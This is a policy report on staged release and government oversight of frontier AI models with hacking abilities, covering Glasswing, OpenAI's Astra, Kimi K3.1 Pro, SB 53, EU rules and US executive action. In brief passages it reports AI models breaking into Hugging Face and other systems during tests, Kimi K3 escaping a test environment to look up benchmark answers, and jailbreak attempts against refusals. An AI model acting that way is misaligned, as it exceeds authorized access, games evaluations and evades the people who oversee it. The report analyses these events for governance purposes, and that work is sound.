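Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The model rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were in fact high or critical. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

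### Whether defenders gained time

A head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers find the same flaws. After defenders find a flaw, someone still has to confirm it, report it, write a patch and get users to install it.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, checked the program's results against Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, as of November 2, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers. By that measure, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

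The true share is probably higher. Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 patched flaws, including those whose maintainers never replied to the report, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the figures. The table combines these figures with Garrity's earlier count in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

| Open-source flaws | Early September | November 2 |
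|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in these two months. The dashboard gained 208 fixes in the same period, so the ledger is a poor measure of how quickly flaws are being fixed. Many reports were also recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

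Even by the better figure, maintainers had patched only 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. At 208 patches every eight weeks, the other 4,458 would take more than three years. Some of those reports are false alarms, since Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no security flaw. But even if half of all the reports were wrong, maintainers would have patched only about a quarter of the real flaws.

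*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports AISI's finding that leading open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap also holds for Mythos Preview, attackers could have had a comparable model by about November, when most of the reported open-source flaws still had no patch.

Companies that repaired their own software gained more, as Mozilla's results show. Outsiders can't measure the total, because the ledger doesn't include flaws that partners found and patched in their own products. The head start therefore seems to have worked for organizations with paid security staff, but much less well for volunteers.

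VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. This is mildly reassuring about those flaws, but it is weak evidence that a general release would have been safe, because most attackers never had the model.

The program also created a new danger, because Anthropic now holds a long list of unpatched flaws that would be valuable to a thief. SecurityPal (2026), a security company's critique, notes that Anthropic publishes only a cryptographic fingerprint of each undisclosed flaw until a patch exists. This hides the details from readers of the ledger but gives no protection if someone steals the original list.

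In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. It had found over 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software and reviewed about 6,000, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service lets projects request scans, which gives maintainers more control over their workload. A future program could go further by paying for patches in proportion to the flaws it reports, since a better model would otherwise mostly add to the backlog.

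### OpenAI's conditions for Astra

OpenAI combined a short limited release of GPT-6 Astra with a longer restriction on its hacking abilities. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI set out two conditions for releasing a model at its "Critical" level. Safeguards had to prevent attackers from using the model against well-protected systems, and had to detect and contain harmful actions the model took without being asked.

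For the first condition, OpenAI tested Astra with requests designed to get around its refusal to help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again, and if 20 attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore also relied on filters outside the model and stricter limits for accounts it considered risky.

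For the second, OpenAI placed tempting targets around difficult hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI added a monitor that can stop a task when the model seems to exceed its authority. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may then be able to review the action before continuing, while a task running through the API stops. Asking the user is reasonable when an agent has misunderstood someone with good intentions. But a malicious user would approve the action, so the monitor cannot replace the filters against misuse.

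OpenAI released Astra to selected organizations on September 3 and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses came first so they could deal with vulnerabilities. A few days is too short for that, because in Anthropic's program serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, even after someone had confirmed them.

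The longer restriction was more useful. A small group of testers got Astra's advanced hacking abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them later to defenders in a program called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic similarly blocks most hacking work in its public models but lets security professionals apply for fewer blocks, as *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains. Restricting only the dangerous abilities lets most people use a model for ordinary work before every such ability is made safe, but it depends on filters that can distinguish ordinary uses from dangerous ones.

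OpenAI's conditions covered the right dangers, but the company did not say in advance what refusal rate would be high enough, or what would have to happen before more defenders got access.

### Who picks the first users

Developers usually choose their own early users, although the US government approved the first customers for GPT-5.6. In June 2026 Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and for most could affect more than 100 million people. Each organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

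This rule sends help where one repair protects the most people, but it also favors large organizations. SecurityPal argues that big companies gained most from Glasswing while volunteers fell behind, and the November figures support this. Large partners may also gain commercially. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were early users and sell access to the model through their cloud services, and a model that is good at finding flaws is also good at writing software.

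The choice of countries raises a similar problem. Anthropic planned the expansion with the US and allied governments. People everywhere benefit when Microsoft repairs a product they use, but a government outside the group can't scan its own tax or hospital systems with the model. Governments inside the group might learn of flaws they would rather exploit than report. Access should therefore require users to promptly report any flaw they find in someone else's software.

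*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of the field, proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose early users. This would bring in a wider range of uses and protect auditors, who might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results. The board could reserve places for small maintainers, poorer countries and critics of the company. It would need its own security experts, because admitting one careless or dishonest user could defeat the purpose of restricting access.

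Anthropic's newer program is at least open to applications. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) lists three levels called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Users accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). Anthropic still decides who qualifies and has kept Mythos models restricted to vetted organizations. A US export order also interrupted access to Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5.

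### When to widen access

A developer or regulator should write down the conditions for the next step before the first users get access. The process for a model with strong hacking abilities could look like this.

| Step | Whom to admit | What to watch | What must be true before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent testers and a few major software maintainers | Ways around the safeguards; actions nobody authorized | Testers find no unrepaired way to get help with a serious attack |
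| 2 | Hundreds of defenders, including small projects | Misuse, leaked accounts, and the time from report to patch | Users have installed patches for an agreed share of the most serious flaws |
| 3 | The public, with hacking abilities blocked | Attempts to get around the block; legitimate work it stops | Monitoring works at this scale, and a named party can cut off access |
| 4 | More vetted users for the blocked abilities | Whether approved users keep to their stated purpose | Another review for each wider group |

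Good behavior during a small release is limited evidence that a wider release will be safe. If 50 organizations each send 1,000 requests a day for 30 days without a serious incident, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of serious incidents is below 1 in 500,000 requests. At a billion requests a day, that would still allow up to 2,000 serious incidents daily. Vetted users also have little reason to attack the safeguards, so the developer has to pay skilled people to try.

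If a tester bypasses the safeguards, the developer should return to the previous step and stay there until it has fixed them and someone else has checked the fix.

A head start also needs an end date or a regular review. Once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding this one mainly hurts defenders who are not on the list. The developer may still have good reasons to keep blocking attacks, but the original argument for limiting access to a small group no longer applies.

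### Open weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can't widen access to a model in steps once it has published the model's weights. OpenAI could release GPT-2 in stages only because it had four separate models to publish. It could withhold the next model at any point, but it couldn't take back those it had already published.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, offered its model Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on October 23, 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot had noticed that the model got better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

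Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Moonshot gave it the source code, the program and a short hint, and allowed it three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

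Removing the data undid 9.5 points of a 57-point increase, about a sixth. Much of the ability evidently comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The decision at a checkpoint should therefore depend on the ability that remains, regardless of how much the developer removed. Testers should also try to restore the lost ability by retraining the model on hacking material.

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. In Moonshot's own test, a rival open model from DeepSeek also scored higher than K3.1 Pro, at 85.7%. Moonshot adds that open weights help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. Defenders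 can also use open weights without anyone's permission, which matters to those whom Anthropic or OpenAI has not given access.

However, the comparison with closed models understates the added risk, because those models have filters and account checks that a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro lacks. Like any test of marginal risk, the rule also needs an upper limit, because it permits more dangerous open models each time the closed ones improve.

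The period between hosting a model and publishing its weights is the last chance for an outside check. The British and American institutes used it to test Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on July 16, 2026, with plans to publish the weights by July 27. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model much worse at hacking than the most recent frontier models. Eleven days is very little time for testing, and the assessment was only preliminary. In August, too late to affect the decision to publish, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

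A safer rule would guarantee independent testers a fixed period with the weights before publication. If the retrained model exceeded a score set in advance, the developer could keep hosting the full model and publish a smaller one that passes, much as OpenAI at first published only the smaller versions of GPT-2.

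## General release decided by the company under disclosure laws

Under the disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois, a company decides by its own rules when to release a hosted frontier model to the public. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are somewhat stricter.

### How OpenAI decided on Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers AI abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

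Staff test the model and write one report on its capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group then advises the company's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee. GPT-6 Astra went from first warning to first customers in less than a month:

- **August 7, 2026.** OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability and paused some of its work, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*.
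- **August 18.** OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the company's newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.
- **September 1.** OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model and published its conditions for release.
- **September 3.** The first organizations outside the company got access.

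Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. It had not specified them in August, yet it seems to have paused only part of its training. OpenAI published its conditions two days before the first release. It had therefore set the danger threshold in advance, but it wrote the standard for safeguards while preparing to launch the model that had to meet it.

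OpenAI could have set at least some measurable targets for safeguards well before Astra was ready, although it is partly true that nobody can specify them for a model that doesn't exist yet.

The process also depends on OpenAI estimating a model's abilities correctly. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's newer policy is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if tests cannot rule it out, which is the right default as long as the company runs the tests.

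The latest published version of the framework still seems to be the one from April 2025. OpenAI linked to it in its classification of Astra and appears not to have published a finished replacement by early December. Meanwhile, OpenAI has added reviews before internal use and is working on rules for safety cases in training.

Anthropic's process is similar. Under its 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust also received high-risk cases. Its trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so they can object to a launch without losing money, but the policy did not give them a veto.

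### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended "trust but verify", in which companies choose their safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. SB 53 followed in September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators had dropped some of its safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them.

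The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework on catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would count under the law but fall below the scale of harm that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses.

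The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) adds that the company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Every three months, the company sends the state a summary of its risk assessments for internal use, according to the National Law Review.

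The company must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report summarizes the risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators took part, but the company may leave out trade secrets and security details. A substantially modified model needs a new report. The company defines "substantial" in its own framework, which gives wide discretion to a developer that updates its models every few weeks.

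Employees can report dangers anonymously within the company or go to the authorities. The whistleblower protection covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). An engineer on another team who saw a colleague dismiss an alert might not be covered. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that an employee who sues can win a court order and legal fees but not damages.

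According to the California Legislature's summary, the act also overrides local rules on the same subject, so a Californian city could not regulate an AI laboratory the way Cambridge regulated recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT in 1977.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, duties and enforcement as nearly identical, apart from the Illinois audits. However, New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, and its act appears to leave whistleblower protection to general labor law. The New York details below come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois dates come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

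| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Documents | Public safety framework; public report on each model | Much as in California | Much as in California | Framework and model report to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries if needed |
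| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Reports required, on similar terms | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Independent evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Similar civil penalties | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
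| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer that learns, even during training, that a model will exceed this threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice sets out specific steps for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies.

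OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for the EU duties, and its board oversees the risks. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models, but it won't treat an update as necessary if it plans to release a better model within a month. OpenAI sometimes releases models only weeks apart, so this exception could apply often.

These duties may limit Europeans' access to new models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard et al., 2026) notes that companies have sometimes released models there late or not at all. Safety rules did not necessarily cause these delays, and Britain has no comparable law on frontier models.

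### When a company has to report an incident

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone tampers with or steals the weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

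The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so probably only the last could apply, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI could argue that the break-in happened during a test. The state could answer that the test was designed to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI. A definition that leaves doubt about a case where models broke into another company's servers is too narrow.

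If the incident was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on July 5, when it began treating the activity as a security matter, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8 and California's 15-day deadline on July 20. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't help if the company isn't looking for incidents. Anthropic's model carried out a break-in in January 2026, and the company took about seven months to notice. No law based on discovery would have required a report during that time. Regulators could fix this by requiring companies to search the records of high-risk tests within a fixed time.

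The EU has a similar problem with definitions. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about which incidents must be reported.

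### The first year of SB 53

Companies now publish more about their procedures. OpenAI (2026) released its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to meet both California's SB 53 and the EU code. SB 53 had taken effect almost five months earlier, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was already public, so the date alone does not show that OpenAI broke the law.

Outsiders can verify much less. Companies send their quarterly summaries on internal use to the state. California will publish anonymized incident totals only from 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025), so after a year the public cannot tell whether companies reported no incidents or fifty. States may not know what other states have received either, although *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests they could share confidential reports through a system that financial regulators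 already use.

The two main assessments of these laws are favorable. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues value SB 53 mainly as a source of evidence for later laws. They say California still has to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

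Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, helped lead the state report that proposed "trust but verify" and now works at Anthropic. An adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another writer to the state office that receives incident reports. They know the subject well, but they are not neutral judges of the approach. Their list of gaps is more persuasive because it goes against their interest.

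No fine under SB 53 appears to be public. The best-known accusation came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. As Fortune reported, the group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards its own framework required.

The dispute was about a few words in the Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability. The framework describes part of the danger as arising "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI denied any violation and argued that it needed the safeguards only for a model with both abilities. A company that writes its own rules can benefit from their ambiguities, at least until a court interprets them.

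Only California's attorney general can bring such a case. The Criterion AI, a blog relaying a Reuters interview, describes the attorney general's plan for an AI oversight program. The investigation it mentions is about sexual images made with xAI's chatbot, which is a separate issue.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Speed is the best argument for leaving the decision to the company. A company can release a repaired model the same day, whereas a regulator with a six-month queue might keep a faulty one in use. Companies also know more about their models than any agency does. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that disclosure leaves room to experiment while experts still disagree about which standards to set, and lets lawmakers respond to demonstrated harm.

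Disclosure laws also give developers' promises some legal force. Under SB 53, a developer that ignores its own safety policy risks a fine, whereas before 2026 it risked mainly embarrassment.

California's $1 million fine is small, though. It equals about 18 hours' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, and less than half an hour's for one with $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine for the larger company would be $600 million. A launch expected to earn a company tens of millions of dollars would still be profitable after the Californian fine.

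SB 53's more serious weakness is that it sets no minimum standard. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could comply by publishing a policy that says it does almost nothing about these risks. It could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new policy. Because the company has 30 days after a change to publish its reasons, it could weaken a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. Penalties for breaking commitments may even encourage companies to make vaguer ones that are harder to break.

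Two changes to the law would help without requiring companies to get approval for releases. If a company weakened one of its rules, the law could delay the change until 30 days after publication, so that it could not apply to a launch already under way. The law could also require companies to make a few minimum promises, such as monitoring every training run in which a frontier model uses tools.

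Audits would show whether companies keep their promises. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* objects that the Illinois audits could be inconsistent or meaningless without an agreed way to evaluate models. This is a fair criticism of audits that try to certify a model as safe, but an auditor doesn't need an agreed measure of danger to check whether monitoring covered every run, or whether the advisory group saw the test results before leadership decided.

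The companies now support more than disclosure. OpenAI, for example, wants common transparency rules and stronger public institutions to test models before release. In December, California lawmakers introduced bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI that improves itself, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### Recognizing failure from outside

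A late safety report is the easiest sign to spot. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Under SB 53, that excuse would now work only for new models below the computing threshold of 10^26 operations.

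A thin report is harder to recognize. It gives test scores but omits the version tested, the number of attempts and the score that would have stopped the release. If the report names outside testers, a reader should check what they could not examine.

Readers should also compare dated versions of a company's policy, especially those from the month before a release, to catch late rule changes. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since few companies can stop a determined employee with access. But anyone who checked the model against the policy on launch day would have seen that it passed, but not that the standard had been stricter two weeks earlier.

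Some documents repeat a legal duty without committing the company to anything. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a section on harmful manipulation, as the EU code requires, but calls the approach "exploratory" and sets no risk levels. Readers can judge any such promise by asking what evidence would prove that the company had broken it.

| OpenAI's commitment | What would show a breach? |
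|---|---|
| Publish material changes and reasons within 30 days | A changed document with no published explanation after 30 days |
| Assess the framework at least every 12 months | Internal records, which an auditor could request |
| Not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" | Very little, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable |
| Remediate incidents "as appropriate" | Almost nothing |
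| "May solicit" advice from outside experts | Nothing, since asking nobody would also comply |

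## General release that a government can delay or block

In June 2026 the US government used requests and export controls to hold up three leading AI models, although Congress had passed no law for that purpose. A government can also require companies to register a service before opening it to the public, as China does. Several proposals in Congress would let an official or a judge stop a dangerous model.

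### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. He had planned to sign a similar draft on May 21 but canceled at the last moment. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied against the draft overnight. It would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the model was released to partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR, some in the industry wanted 14 days. The signed order allows 30.

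The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. Federal agencies design a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government, while still working on a model, whether it is covered.
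4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Only hacking ability counts, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the process. The 30 days also come before the limited release, so the government has no formal role in the later decision to open the model to everyone.

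The order's section on new models does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This rules out a process like drug approval, to which some officials had compared the planned oversight. But the order leaves the government's powers under other laws intact, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

### Three models held up in June

On June 12 Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline because of a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access to them. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 and access returned the next day, 19 days after the models went offline, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

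An order that bars foreigners from using a hosted model can cut off Americans too. If a company can't reliably tell which users are foreign, it has to block everyone or risk breaking the law.

In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) describes a letter in which five Democratic senators questioned the grounds for this order. They wanted clear, public rules instead of White House instructions that keep changing.

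Two weeks later, officials approved the first users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 one by one for 13 days before its public release. They did so before the rules for choosing users were ready, as the agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework for such reviews.

Delays of 13 and 19 days are short compared with the months a drug review takes. The lack of published reasons is more troubling, because outsiders can't tell whether the government found a real danger in any of the three models, or whether the companies had fixed it by the time the restrictions ended.

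### The unpublished framework

On August 3 an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The tests and thresholds are classified, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework is unclassified, but the White House has kept it private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so companies subject to the framework could comment on rules that the public cannot read.

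*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it leaves out open-weight models. One argument for this is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones. Another is that the US government cannot make Chinese developers submit their models, so a review might only slow their American competitors.

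The exemption is still hard to justify. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking by only 4 to 7 months, so if a closed model's hacking skill triggers a government review in June, an open model with the same skill could be free to download, without review, by the end of the year. A test that applied only above the classified threshold would not affect most open models.

### How voluntary the reviews are

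Under the order, a company can refuse a review without breaking the law. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order does almost nothing to protect Americans. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary character a fiction and warned that officials could use the order to gain control over other aspects of AI.

The events of June support Thierer's view of the pressure companies face. Ten days after the government promised cooperation in the order, an Anthropic product went offline because of a different law, and every other developer could see this. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted by Gao, calls the result a soft compliance system, in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

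Sanders is right too, because this kind of pressure protects the public only when officials choose to apply it. A request also leaves a company with little to appeal, since it formally agreed to wait. A law that let the government block a model under stated conditions could be fairer to developers than a request they are afraid to refuse.

### What secrecy does to the public's say

The framework doesn't give people outside the process even the lowest kind of say, which is being informed. They can't look up which models the government tested, how long the testing took, or what changed as a result. They also haven't seen the threshold, so they can't object to it.

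Some of this secrecy is sensible. Published hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass the tests. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish the kinds of danger it looks for, along with each model's name, the dates of the review, the outcome and a short explanation. Congress and the press could then ask why the government delayed one model and not another.

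### Registration in China

In China, companies need government approval before they release most chatbots to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The company tests its own model, and the provincial and national offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) review the results.

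A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. When a model is tested on a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

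The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, 44 more than three months earlier, and the total is probably much higher now. Registration evidently has not stopped a large industry from growing. The count does not show how many companies gave up, or what others removed from their models to pass.

The assessment is a real checkpoint, but it deals mostly with the content a model produces, so a model that is excellent at hacking could pass it. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they would miss harm during training or internal use.

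The Chinese system also shows how a state can abuse the power to approve AI models. The same review that stops a chatbot from helping with fraud can stop it from criticizing the government. A democracy that wants a veto over AI models should write the permitted grounds for a veto into law, and political opinions should not be among those grounds.

China is more open than the United States on one point. The CAC publishes lists of registered services, so users can check whether a chatbot has been through the process. Americans have no such list for the White House framework.

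### Three proposals in Congress

American lawmakers are considering giving the government legal power to stop a model. The table compares the main proposals as they stood in autumn 2026.

| Proposal | Who decides | Standard | Burden of proof | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | The government, with a role for federal courts | Whether a model is unsafe; developers must aim to prevent catastrophic risks | Partly on the developer, which may have to prove it takes reasonable steps | Not settled in public |
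| FRONTIER Act (House) | The secretary of commerce | Imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | On the secretary | At once, with a ruling within 30 days of a hearing request |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | On the government, which has to persuade the judge | Evaluators report a threat within 72 hours, then the judge has to act |

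All three would let the government halt a model's release, but none would require its approval for every release. If the government does nothing, the release goes ahead.

**The Senate draft.** Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, led the talks. Their draft would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the secretary of commerce could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps. Who has the burden of proof matters when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, because that side loses if the evidence is unclear.

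The role of the courts was still vague. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, wrote that courts would be involved if the government wanted to block a release, while Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a company challenging the decision in court. The model may stay blocked during the case if the company has to sue, but if the government has to win first, the company can release the model in the meantime, which would make the case pointless for open weights.

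In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group complaining that the draft did too little about advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft, according to the think-tank newsletter Policy Gradients. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the press reported on another House bill, which would create a "kill switch" letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

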